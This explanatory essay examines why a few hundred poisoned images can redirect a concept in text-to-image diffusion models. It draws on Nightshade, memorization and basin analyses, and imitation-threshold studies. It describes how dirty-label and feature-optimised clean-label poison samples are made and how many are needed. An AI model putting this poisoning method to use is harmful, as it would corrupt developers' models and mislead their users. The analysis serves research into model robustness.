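# Why sparse training data for one concept lets a few images steer a diffusion model

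## How a diffusion model learns what a word looks like

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Developers train these models on captioned images from the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the datasets behind Stable Diffusion and DALL-E at 500 million to 5 billion images.

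Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago mixed about 100 specially crafted images into 100,000 ordinary ones and trained the model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) further on the mixture. The resulting model mostly drew the wrong thing when a prompt contained one chosen word. They attribute this partly to concept sparsity, which means that only a very small part of a large training set relates to any one concept. A concept here is a word or phrase, such as "dog" or "cubism", that a prompt uses to call up an object or a style. Whether sparsity is enough to explain the result depends on what the network computes from a training image and how a word enters that computation.

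### Adding noise and removing it

Each training step begins with a clean image x from the dataset and its caption c. The training program picks a noise level σ and adds random noise of that strength, which gives a noisy image y = x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. A small σ leaves a grainy photograph. A large one leaves something that looks like static. The network, or denoiser, receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and returns an estimate D of the clean image. The program then measures how far the estimate lies from the truth and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the error. Over the whole of training, the aim is to minimise the average of

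‖D(x + σz, σ, c) − x‖²

over all image-caption pairs, all draws of noise and a wide range of noise levels. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the objective in this form, without the caption. Stable Diffusion's network predicts the noise instead of the clean image, but the difference is one of bookkeeping: subtracting σ times the predicted noise from the noisy image gives the clean estimate, up to a rescaling of the input.

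This objective doesn't measure whether the caption matches the image. If a picture of a cat has the caption "a dog in the park", that training step pushes the model toward producing the cat for that caption.

To generate an image, a sampling program starts from pure noise at the highest noise level and uses the same network to estimate the clean image. It then moves the noisy image part of the way towards that estimate while lowering σ. Dodson and colleagues write the path as dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ, so a step that cuts the noise level by one percent moves the image one percent of the way to the current estimate. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image, and the process repeats until almost no noise remains.

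Along this path, the layout forms before the detail. Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed the intermediate estimates of FLUX.1 through a 50-step run in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, on a scale where σ = 1 is pure noise and σ = 0 is the finished image. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were in place at about σ = 0.97 and the orb in her hand appeared by about 0.9, after which the composition no longer changed. They also split the images into five bands from coarse to fine and compared each intermediate estimate with the final picture. The two coarsest bands reached an agreement of 0.5 while σ was still above 0.95, but the finest did not reach it until σ was below 0.87. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports the same order, with fine detail complete only at the very end.

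A training image that affects the denoiser only at low noise may add a texture or a brushstroke, but it presumably acts too late to turn a dog into a cat. Duan and colleagues subtracted whatever the images from one prompt had in common, so their figures show when the random starting noise determines how those images differ, and only indirectly when the prompt's subject appears. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) reaches the compatible view that different subgroups of images in the data merge at high noise, and that this part of the process controls the structure and diversity of the output.

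### What perfect training would produce

Under a squared error, the best possible estimate is an average: the mean of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, each in proportion to its probability. A dataset is finite, so one can write this optimum down exactly. For training images x₁ to x_N, leaving captions aside, the exact denoiser is

D*(y, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

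The numerator shrinks as the squared distance between the noisy image and the training image grows, and the denominator makes the weights add up to one. The lower the noise level σ, the more the weights favor closer training images. Suppose the dataset has only two images, and the noisy image is at distance 3 from one and 4 from the other. At σ = 5, the weights are about 53 and 47 percent, and the estimate is a blur of both. At σ = 1, they are 97 and 3 percent, and the estimate is nearly a copy of the closer image. Shah and colleagues describe each training image as pulling the noisy image towards itself, with a force that depends on distance.

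A model that reached this optimum would have little use, because it could only reproduce its training data. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) proved in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* that generation with the exact denoiser ends either at a training image or on a boundary where two or more training images are equally near. A real model can therefore produce something new only because it doesn't reach the optimum.

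How closely a real network follows the exact denoiser depends heavily on the amount of training data. Dodson and colleagues trained one network on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and another of the same kind on 50,000. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Copies made up 92.2 percent of the outputs from the network trained on 1,000 images, and the network trained on 50,000 produced none. Even the network that copied departed from the exact denoiser's formula at many individual noise levels. The formula is therefore useful for working out the direction in which a training image pulls, but it predicts poorly what a network trained on plenty of data will draw.

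### Where the caption enters

When captions are added, the exact denoiser's weighted average covers only the training images with the given caption, as Baptista and colleagues show. Most captions on the web are close to unique, so the average will often contain a single image. That image then has a weight of 1 at every noise level, and the exact denoiser returns it even from pure noise. For a caption that never occurred in training, the exact denoiser is undefined.

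A real network has to return something for every caption, and it uses one set of weights for all of them. An update on "a large dog driving a car" therefore also changes the output for "a dog running in snow". *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* (Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that conditional networks smooth across neighbouring conditions, in effect combining their estimates, and that neither a larger network nor more data removed the resulting departure from ideal denoising. The experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and paths through a maze, with positions on a two-dimensional map standing in for text, so they establish the tendency but don't measure how far this smoothing extends in a large text-to-image model. *Lens* (2026) describes a model that accepts prompts in several languages although all of its training captions were in English,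 which is an indirect sign that it extends far.

Such transfer is possible because the denoiser receives the caption as a list of vectors rather than as letters. A text encoder, a separate language network such as CLIP, produces roughly one vector for each word or word fragment, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The SDXL model uses two such encoders (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023).

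The model also works with an encoded version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that most later systems follow, in which an autoencoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent features. The diffusion process runs entirely on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Training this way takes much less computation. The distances in the exact denoiser's formula are therefore distances between latent features. Two pictures can look alike to a person but have latent features that are far apart, if someone has altered one of the pictures for that purpose.

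Words and image regions meet in a component called cross-attention. Every position in the latent grid produces a query vector, and every caption vector produces a key and a value. The network compares each query with all the keys, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and passes to each position the corresponding mixture of values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. A position where a dog's ear is taking shape may thus draw mostly on the vector for "dog". The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are themselves products of training, so image-caption pairs determine which visual content a word brings in. Shan and colleagues made the shares visible as maps. In a clean model the map for "hat" outlined a hat. After they had poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 200 images, it outlined a banana, the object that they had chosen as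 the replacement.

Newer models place text and image vectors in one sequence and let all of them attend to one another. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes it in Qwen-Image. These models still learn the link between a word and a region from the training pairs. But SDXL uses separate cross-attention, so applying the exact numbers from its poisoning results to the newer design would be a guess.

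Classifier-free guidance is a further device that makes the output follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly withheld the condition during part of training, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. For text, an empty caption can play this role. At generation the sampler computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

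D_guided = D(y, σ, no caption) + s · [D(y, σ, c) − D(y, σ, no caption)]

When s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary estimate for the caption, and a larger s pushes the estimate further in the direction the caption indicates. Ho and Salimans, who worked with class labels, found that stronger guidance improved image quality but reduced variety. If training has shifted the estimate for "dog" towards cats, the term in brackets includes that shift, and s multiplies it along with everything else the caption contributes.

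### Outliers and poison

An outlier here means a training image that lies far from the other images of its concept. It isn't necessarily an error. Shah and colleagues, building on earlier work about classifiers, point out that a large dataset contains many subgroups with only one example each. Such an example may be the only picture of a real and fairly common kind of thing, in which case learning it helps, or it may be an oddity that is hardly worth learning. A training procedure cannot distinguish these cases from a single example.

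A poison sample is an image-caption pair added to the training data to change what the model learns. In a dirty-label poison sample, the caption does not match the image. To attack "dog", Shan and colleagues paired captions that mention dogs but not cats with images that show cats but not dogs. People can easily see the mismatch, and software that compares images with captions can detect it too.

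A clean-label poison sample avoids the mismatch. Its image looks right to a person but resembles another concept in the model's features. Shan and colleagues start from a real photograph of a dog with a fitting caption, and have the model generate a picture of a cat as an anchor. An optimisation program then searches for a small change δ to the photograph that minimises

‖F(photograph + δ) − F(anchor)‖²

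where F is the model's feature extractor, under a cap on how visible the change may be. A viewer still sees a dog. The denoiser trains on features close to those of a cat, under the caption of a dog.

Whether an image is poison is a separate question from whether it is an outlier. A single cat image labelled "dog" is an outlier among the dog images, but a hundred similar cat images with that label also have one another as close neighbours.

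### Retained, generated or dominant

People sometimes say that a poisoned model "trusts an outlier," which conflates three questions that require different measurements.

Memorization here means that the trained network keeps a trace of one particular training image. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) test for it without generating new images. They feed the training image to the denoiser at a fixed noise level, feed the output back in, and repeat. If the result stays close to the original, the image has its own basin, a set of noisy images that repeated denoising brings back to it. The highest noise level at which the result stays close is the image's critical scale.

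In the second sense, a model has memorized an image if it generates copies of it, which researchers test by drawing many samples and looking for copies. An experiment by López Amado and colleagues shows that a model can retain an image without generating it. They added foreign images to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, trained models on the result and drew 100,000 samples from each. Near-copies of an added image appeared only once the training data contained about eight copies of it, however unusual the image was. Yet their retention test could detect the most unusual images, coloured handwritten digits among photographs, when the data contained just one copy. An image far from the others has room for its own basin, but the chance that random noise ends up there depends on the image's share of the data. These were small models trained without captions, so the threshold of eight copies can't be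 assumed to hold for Stable Diffusion.

To test whether poisoning displaces a concept's normal images, Shan and colleagues measure the whole range of pictures that a word produces. They prompt a poisoned model with "a photo of" the concept, generate 1,000 images, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of images that no longer show the concept, as judged by either an automatic classifier or human raters. Clean models score below 8 percent with the classifier because of ordinary mistakes. A model could retain an outlier, or even reproduce it once in several thousand images, without visibly changing this rate. The rate can also rise without any copying, since any cat generated for "dog" counts as a success. With clean-label poison, a faithful copy would even count against the attack, because the poison images look like dogs to a person.

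## The view that a concept's share of the data decides

Before *Nightshade*, the common assumption was that large training sets protected text-to-image models from poisoning. This came from work on classifiers, which sort images into categories. Shan and colleagues cite studies in which a backdoor attack, which makes a classifier fail whenever a hidden trigger appears, needed more than 5 percent of the training data. An indiscriminate attack, which lowers accuracy across the board, needed 20 percent. One backdoor attack on a diffusion model used half the dataset. In a dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs, 20 percent is 120 million, more than an ordinary attacker could put on the web and count on a developer to collect.

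Shan and colleagues argue that the number of poison samples should be compared with the number of clean samples for the targeted concept and its close relatives, rather than with the size of the whole dataset, as in the older estimate. An attacker who wants "dog" to produce cats doesn't need to change what the model draws for "teapot". The poison has to outweigh only the clean images that teach the model "dog" and related concepts such as "puppy" and "wolf". Those images are a tiny part of the dataset, so a number of poison samples that is negligible beside the whole dataset can still be large beside them.

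The attacker in this scenario can post captioned images where a developer's software will collect them, but has no access to the training process or the finished model. Shan's doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), devotes a section to concept sparsity as the source of the vulnerability.

### Counting words and their neighbours

To measure how few training images a concept has, Shan and colleagues counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million image-caption pairs. They describe it as the open dataset that developers of text-to-image models use most. Its captions contain 22,833 different valid English words. Over 92 percent of the nouns appeared in less than 0.04 percent of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000 images. Some nouns that people often use in prompts were also rare in the captions. Shan and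 colleagues took ten nouns from the most common words in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. On average, each appeared in 0.07 percent of the pairs, and six of the ten appeared in 0.04 percent or less.

Word frequency understates how much a model learns about a concept, because the model also learns something about dogs from a picture captioned "a puppy". Semantic frequency therefore also includes pairs that mention a noun close in meaning. Shan and colleagues ran every noun through the CLIP text encoder and treated two nouns as neighbours if their vectors were less than 4.8 apart, a cutoff they chose by measuring the distances between known synonyms. Semantic frequencies were higher than word frequencies, but more than 92 percent of the nouns still fell below 0.2 percent, or 1.2 million images, and the highest was 4.17 percent.

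The table gives six of the ten Midjourney words, with the percentages converted into approximate numbers of images.

| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency |
|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% (1.3 million) | 1.69% (10 million) |
| portrait | 0.17% (1 million) | 3.28% (20 million) |
| dragon | 0.049% (294,000) | 0.104% (624,000) |
| sculpture | 0.032% (192,000) | 0.98% (5.9 million) |
| anime | 0.027% (162,000) | 0.036% (216,000) |
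| alien | 0.0087% (52,000) | 0.012% (72,000) |

"Sculpture" and "anime" occur in captions almost equally often. Counting their neighbours as well gives "sculpture" 27 times as much data but adds very little to "anime". If neighbours protect a concept, "anime" should be a much easier target than "sculpture", whereas word counts alone would suggest that the two are about equally easy. The exact figures depend on the distance cutoff, since a word at 4.7 counts in full and a word at 4.9 doesn't count at all.

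These numbers are higher than the paper's own summary suggests, which puts the training samples for a concept "on the order of thousands". Even "alien", the rarest word in the table, has about 52,000. "Thousands" is accurate for a dataset of a million pairs, such as the one used to train the smallest model in the experiments. If an attacker needs a fifth as many poison samples as there are clean ones, a noun at 0.04 percent of LAION-Aesthetic would require 48,000 poison images, and a concept with a semantic frequency of 0.2 percent would require 240,000. Sparsity would therefore reduce the requirement from 120 million images to tens or hundreds of thousands, but the attacks in *Nightshade* succeeded with a thousand or fewer.

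### Counts in other datasets

Later counts with other methods found the same skew. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from test sets for image models and looked for them in five training datasets, including LAION-Aesthetics. They searched the captions, ran an automatic tagger over the images, and counted an image-caption pair only when both methods found the concept. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. Four of the datasets ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs and were collected and filtered in quite different ways, yet their concept frequencies correlated at between 0.63 and 0.97. The skew therefore seems to come from the web and not from any one developer's choices.

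Their check of both captions and images also exposed a weakness of counting words. In 5 to 36 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset (14 percent for LAION-Aesthetics), the caption and the image had no concepts in common. So some of the "clean" data for a word does nothing to help the model learn it.

Outsiders can't repeat these counts for most current models because the developers don't publish their training data. *CuRe* (2025) used the re-released version of the data behind Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found a long tail in every category of cultural artifact. It can only infer that the unpublished training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 probably has a similar tail, because people's ratings of those models' pictures follow the frequencies in the older dataset about as closely as ratings of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures do.

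*JoyAI-Image* (2026) matched the captions from a pool of billions of images to about 285,000 fine-grained categories. Roughly 2 percent of the categories appeared more than 10 million times each and made up over 30 percent of all occurrences, while about half appeared fewer than 100,000 times each. The developers then kept everything in the categories below 100,000 and thinned out the larger ones, but only for the last and highest-resolution of the three main pretraining stages. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a more thorough scheme that sets a quota of images for each word in a concept vocabulary instead of following raw web frequency.

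Rebalancing of this kind changes the relative shares of concepts but can't make many of them common, because the vocabulary is so large. If every image belonged to ten of the 285,000 categories and the developers balanced them perfectly, each category would still cover only 0.0035 percent of the images. Quotas do, however, prevent outsiders from using a word's frequency on the web to infer how much clean data the model was trained on for that word.

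### Mislabelled pictures against clean ones

Shan and colleagues first tested the argument with plain dirty-label poison. They attacked 121 concepts, 91 common objects and 30 art styles, with replacements such as cows for "car" or cartoons for "cubism". They measured the attack success rate with a CLIP-based classifier, which assigned each generated image to one of these objects or styles, and with paid participants, who rated on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described the image. Either of the two lowest ratings counted as a successful attack.

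The researchers trained one of the four models, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a smaller web dataset. Training took eight days on one data-centre GPU. On average, a target concept and its neighbours had 2,260 clean samples. With 500 poison samples, the attack success rate was 77 percent by the classifier and 82 percent by the human raters. With 1,000, the rates were 92 and 98 percent.

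Five hundred samples are 0.05 percent of a million, a hundredth of the 5 percent that backdoor attacks on classifiers needed. But they are 18 percent of the 2,760 samples that bear on the concept, which is close to the old figure of 20 percent. The comparison is loose because the older attacks had different aims, but it is what one would expect if the mistake was to measure the samples against the whole dataset instead of against those that bear on the concept.

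The other three models were Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, whose developers had already trained them on an average of about 986,000 clean samples per concept. The attack introduced poison during continued training, which updates a trained model on a new and much smaller set of data, in this case 100,000 random pairs from LAION plus the poison. With 750 poison samples the success rate was 85 percent by both measures, and with 1,000 it passed 90 percent. In the sample pictures from SDXL, the effect was weak at 500 poison samples and obvious at 1,000.

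These results support the share argument less than they seem to. The 750 poison samples equal only 0.08 percent of the 986,000 clean samples, so the attack should have failed if all the clean data counted equally. The argument holds only if we count just the data in the new batch. With the same concept frequencies as the original data, 100,000 random pairs would include about 160 clean samples for an average target, and the poison would outnumber them by more than four to one. (An appendix gives the batch size as 50,000 pairs, which would make the ratio nine to one.) Most of the target concept's samples in the data changing the model's weights would then be poison. But counting a concept's samples can't explain why so little new data should override so much old data.

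Art styles were also easier to corrupt than objects. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because a style fills the whole picture, while an object takes up one region. If so, a concept's vulnerability depends on how it appears in an image as well as how often it appears in the data.

The most direct test of the sparsity argument compared 15 objects that differed in frequency. Dirty-label attacks succeeded more often against the sparser ones. Success correlated only weakly with word frequency but strongly with semantic frequency, both in the model trained from scratch and in the three pretrained models. This is good evidence that clean pictures of related concepts make a concept harder to corrupt, as pictures of puppies and wolves do for "dog". Fifteen concepts is a small sample, though, and objects with many near-synonyms may differ from the rest in other respects, such as how varied their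 pictures are. Shan and colleagues avoided such differences by varying the amount of clean data for a given concept, and the number of optimized poison samples they needed rose in proportion to the clean data.

### How many images it takes to learn a name

A dirty-label attack has to replace a meaning that the model has already learned or is learning at the same time. It helps to know how much data a model needs to learn a meaning when nothing competes with it. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated this for people's faces and artists' styles. Their "imitation threshold" is the smallest number of training images of a person or style from which a model can produce a recognisable imitation.

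Verma and colleagues compared different names within existing models. The ideal experiment would train many models, each on a different number of images of the same person, but training even one large model is very expensive. They chose 400 names in each of four groups, with image counts in the training data ranging from zero to about 362,000 for Donald Trump. For each name they generated 1,000 pictures and used a specialised face or style network to score how closely these resembled the training images. They then sorted the names by number of images and used a change-detection algorithm to find the point at which the average score jumped.

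For each name, they also used a classifier to check whether the images whose captions mentioned it showed the person or style in question. On average, only 60 percent did.

| Training data | Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (0.4 billion pairs) | Latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| LAION2B-en (2.3 billion) | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
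| LAION2B-en (2.3 billion) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| LAION-5B (5.85 billion) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

LAION-5B is about 15 times as large as LAION-400M, but the threshold for celebrities is nearly the same in both, and the thresholds for the other three groups are lower in LAION-5B. If a name needed a fixed share of the entire dataset, its threshold should be about 15 times higher in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in other ways, including the text encoder. Still, it supports the sparsity argument's central point that billions of unrelated pictures don't cancel the effect of a few hundred pictures of one person.

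People mostly agreed with the thresholds. Fifteen participants rated generated faces for 40 celebrities, and their judgments of who was recognisable matched the threshold in 82.5 percent of cases. For styles, a single art expert agreed with the threshold in 95 percent of cases. Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model on concepts that were new to it and found that it needed about 250 images. They compare this with an estimate of 234 for the same model. The 234 figure matches the politicians' threshold in an earlier version of the paper, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), but that threshold is 284 or 302 in the final table. The agreement is therefore somewhat less exact than they suggest, though the numbers are of the same order of magnitude.

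Teaching a model a new name takes a few hundred images, close to the 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images that changed the meaning of an established one. The two numbers measure different things, so an attacker can't infer one from the other, but they suggest that displacing an old meaning need not take vastly more images than teaching a new one.

Some names didn't follow the pattern, and one reason is semantic frequency, which can apply even to two spellings of one person's name. The actor Thandiwe Newton has only 172 images under that spelling in LAION2B-en, well below the threshold, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 imitated her far better than other people with similar counts. Another 12,177 images use the older spelling "Thandie Newton". The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so images captioned with one spelling evidently helped the model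 learn the other.

The model couldn't produce a likeness of some other people despite having plenty of images of them. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 images but is alone in only 6. Verma and colleagues suspect that other people in a picture interfere with the link between a name and a face. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which might explain the politicians' lower thresholds. Crowded pictures account for only about a fifth of these failures, and Verma and colleagues found no common cause for the rest.

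The method assumes that every image of a concept contributes equally, which cases like Cobb's show is at best an approximation. The 2024 version of *How Many Images Does It Take?* acknowledges this, noting that a model learns a face better from close-ups of one person than from cluttered scenes. The ratio p/n has the same limitation because it also counts every image equally. Mislabelled pictures that all show a cat and little else may affect the model more than their number suggests, while many of the clean pictures with "dog" in the caption show a dog somewhere behind a family.

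### Why a minority should win

The sparsity argument explains why 500 images are enough to have some effect, but not why they outweigh a larger number of correct ones. If shares alone decided the outcome, a model trained on 2,260 pictures of dogs and 500 of cats, all with captions about dogs, would draw a cat about 18 percent of the time. The ordinary mistakes of a clean model would raise the failure rate to perhaps 25 percent, but the classifier measured 77 percent.

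Part of the discrepancy may come from the count of 2,260 clean samples, which includes neighbours. A picture of a wolf presumably teaches the model less about "dog" than a picture of a dog does. Shan and colleagues report that "dog" appears in 0.1 percent of captions in large training sets. If the same held for Conceptual Captions, a million of its pairs would include about 1,000 captions with the word. Udandarao and colleagues found that caption and image had nothing in common in 17 percent of that dataset's pairs, which would leave around 830 useful ones. The 500 poison samples would then be 38 percent of the total. For a word at 0.04 percent, they would be a majority. The discrepancy may therefore largely disappear for rare words with few neighbours, but for a word like "dog" a wide gap remains between 38 percent and the measured rates.

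Udandarao and colleagues evaluated 24 text-to-image models and found that output quality rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 images gave the same gain as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If each additional clean image contributes less, a large stock of them protects a concept less than its size suggests, which might help explain why 986,000 clean samples gave so little protection. But the finding compares different concepts, so it is at most indirect evidence about two sets of images competing for the same word. It also fits poorly with the results for attackers, who needed proportionally more poison as clean data increased, since a logarithmic effect would produce a much slower rise.

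The excess is not unique to *Nightshade*. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) examined diffusion models trained on data in which some images had a visual mark, or trigger, added to them. At every poisoning rate in the study, the mark was more common in the generated images than in the training set. When only 1 percent of the data was poisoned, most of the excess came from images that matched the prompt but contained the mark. Stronger classifier-free guidance increased the excess, especially at higher poisoning rates. Guidance could therefore turn a slight tendency towards cats into a clear one. But it would presumably also strengthen a tendency towards dogs, which is what one would expect when dogs are in the majority.

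A share also doesn't capture differences between poison sets of the same size. Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 ordinary mislabelled images for a reliable attack, but only about 100 optimized images against the same concepts and clean data.

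## The view that isolated images keep their pull during denoising

The exact denoiser weights training images by their distance from the noisy image, so two images with equal shares of the data can differ greatly in their effect. In a crowded region, dozens of training images lie at about the same distance from any noisy image, and the denoiser's estimate blends them. Near an isolated image, every other training image is so much farther away that its weight almost vanishes, and the estimate is nearly a copy of the isolated image. If trained networks behave the same way, a few unusual images could control part of what a model draws because there are no similar images to blend them with.

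### One outlier on a line

Suppose that an image is a single number. Nine clean images lie at 0, one outlier lies at 10, and the current noisy image is at 8, which is 2 away from the outlier and 8 away from the clean images. By the exact denoiser's formula, the outlier's weight divided by the weight of one clean image is

exp((8² − 2²) / 2σ²) = exp(30 / σ²)

At σ = 10, this ratio is only 1.35. The nine clean images together outweigh the outlier, which gets 13 percent of the total weight, and the estimate is 1.3. At σ = 2, the ratio is about 1,800, so the outlier gets 99.5 percent of the weight and the estimate is 9.95. The same noisy image therefore moves towards the clean images at high noise and towards the outlier at low noise.

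Adding clean images at 0 changes the estimates as follows.

| Clean images | Estimate at σ = 10 | Estimate at σ = 2 | Estimate at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.3 | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| 999 | 0.01 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 99,999 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

The combined weight of the clean images grows only in proportion to their number, while the effect of distance is exponential and grows very quickly as the noise falls. At σ = 1, the outlier has about ten trillion times the weight of a single clean image, so even a billion clean images would move the estimate by less than a thousandth.

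### Basins and the critical scale

A single estimate doesn't show where repeated denoising at a fixed noise level ends up. López Amado and colleagues prove that each step of the exact denoiser moves the image uphill on the density of the training data blurred with noise at that level. Each peak of this density has its own basin, the set of starting images that repeated denoising moves to that peak. At low noise, every training image has its own peak. As the noise rises, the peaks of close neighbours merge, then those of whole clusters, until a single peak remains near the average of the data.

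In the example with nine clean images and σ = 2, the outlier's basin begins at about 6, so repeated denoising takes the noisy image at 8 to the outlier. With 999 clean images, the basin begins at about 8.4. The image at 8 now moves to 6.4, then 0.4, then 0, but an image at 9 still ends up beside the outlier. With 99,999 clean images, the outlier has no basin at this noise level, so even an image that starts at exactly 10 ends up at 0.

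López Amado and colleagues demonstrated a basin of attraction in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by covering part of a memorized training image with a grey square. Repeated denoising with the image's own caption converged to the original image. At a higher noise level, the same partly covered image led to a different one.

To measure an image's critical scale in a real network, López Amado and colleagues choose a number of steps and a tolerance, which is a fixed fraction of the image's length as a vector. The image counts as retained if it never moves farther than the tolerance during those steps. They then search for the highest noise level at which the image is retained.

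### Why distance counts for more than share

For the exact denoiser, López Amado and colleagues work out the critical scale in a case like the example, where an image with share θ of the data lies at distance d from a single point that holds everything else. Along the line between the two, the denoiser's output is an S-shaped function of its input. The curve is steep when d is large compared with σ, and a smaller share shifts it towards the outlier. Repeated denoising comes to rest where output equals input. A steep curve has three such points: one near the clean images, one near the outlier, and an unstable one in between that marks the edge of the basin. As the noise rises, the curve flattens, and the edge moves towards the outlier's resting point. At the critical scale the two meet and disappear. For small θ, this happens at roughly

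σ_c ≈ d / √(2 log(1/θ))

where log is the natural logarithm. A short calculation explains the form. At the outlier's own position, its distance to itself is zero, while the rest of the data has a combined weight, relative to the outlier's, of about (1/θ) · exp(−d²/2σ²). Setting that to 1 and solving for σ gives the formula.

The formula somewhat overestimates the critical scale because the outlier loses its basin a little before the two sides balance. López Amado and colleagues solved the equation numerically and found that the true value is 74 percent of the formula's (about 0.24d) at a share of one in a hundred, 83 percent (0.19d) at one in ten thousand and 87 percent (0.17d) at one in a million. Cutting the share by a factor of ten thousand therefore lowers the critical scale by only about a third, and moving the outlier one and a half times as far away would offset the reduction.

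In the one-dimensional example, the outlier keeps its basin up to σ = 3.0 with 9 clean images, 2.1 with 999 and 1.8 with 99,999. For comparison, two equally common images that lie 1 apart merge at σ = 0.5. An outlier keeps its basin at higher noise levels when a concept has fewer clean images, because it makes up a larger share of the data, but its distance from those images has a much larger effect.

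Dodson and colleagues reached a similar result without reducing the data to two points. They proved that an image very probably gets almost all the weight in the average for its own noisy versions, as long as σ is below a limit proportional to the distance to its nearest neighbour. The size of the dataset affects the limit only through a logarithm.

Real photographs have many neighbours at different distances, so it isn't obvious which distance to use in the formula. López Amado and colleagues ran the exact denoiser on a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with foreign images mixed in. Using the distance to the nearest neighbour gave critical scales that were off by 43 percent. Using a measure that includes all the other images, with more weight on close ones, reduced the error to between 7 and 10 percent. With that measure, doubling an image's distance multiplied its critical scale by 1.95, while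 doubling its number of copies multiplied the scale by 1.06.

### Isolated images in trained networks

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested whether isolation also matters in networks that don't reach the exact optimum. In their theory, the model's behavior near a point depends on the expected number of training images within a certain radius. If the dataset is large enough for this number to be large, the model can interpolate. If the number is far below one, any training image in the area is isolated and the model copies it. A single model can therefore copy training images in some regions and generate new ones in others.

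They trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and measured each training image's isolation as its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They then matched each generated sample to its closest training image and counted how many of those samples were near-copies. The fraction of near-copies was larger for more isolated images. As the training set grew, copying lasted longest in the sparse regions. Networks also copied pictures of trucks and cars more than pictures of airplanes and ships, which resemble one another more, probably because of their blue backgrounds.

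Another experiment by Merger and Goldt shows that an image's isolation depends on the rest of the training set, not on how strange the image looks. They trained networks on a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits. The digits look nothing like photographs but a lot like one another, and the networks copied them less than the photographs. A large group of similar poison images would presumably not count as isolated either, however different they are from a concept's clean images.

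These copy rates cover only the samples that landed nearest to a particular image, so they don't measure how often a model generates that image. An isolated image could have a copy rate of 100 percent based on two samples out of many thousands.

### Planting outliers among photographs

López Amado and colleagues trained two networks in their experiment with foreign images among 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They took the added images from four sources: more CIFAR-10 photographs, photographs of kinds of objects not in CIFAR-10, pictures of house numbers, and coloured handwritten digits. They matched the added images to the photographs in overall brightness and amount of detail as closely as they could, because such properties also affect the critical scale.

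One network received 36 images from each source, and the other received 36 different ones, so every added image could be tested against a network that had never trained on it. Six images appeared once, six appeared twice, and so on up to 32 copies. Another 100 images from each source were left out of both networks as a reference. An image counted as retained if its critical scale was higher than that of 95 percent of the reference images from the same source.

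Ordinary photographs and the unfamiliar objects needed about eight copies to pass this test, and house numbers needed four. The test flagged 8 of the 12 coloured digits that appeared once and all 12 that appeared twice. The typical single-copy digit had a critical scale three times as high in the network trained on it as in the other network.

Generating an image, by contrast, took about eight copies regardless of its source, and at 16 copies every added image appeared among the 100,000 samples. The retention test still flagged 88 percent of the digits that never appeared in a sample. It also flagged 26 percent of the ordinary photographs that never appeared, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

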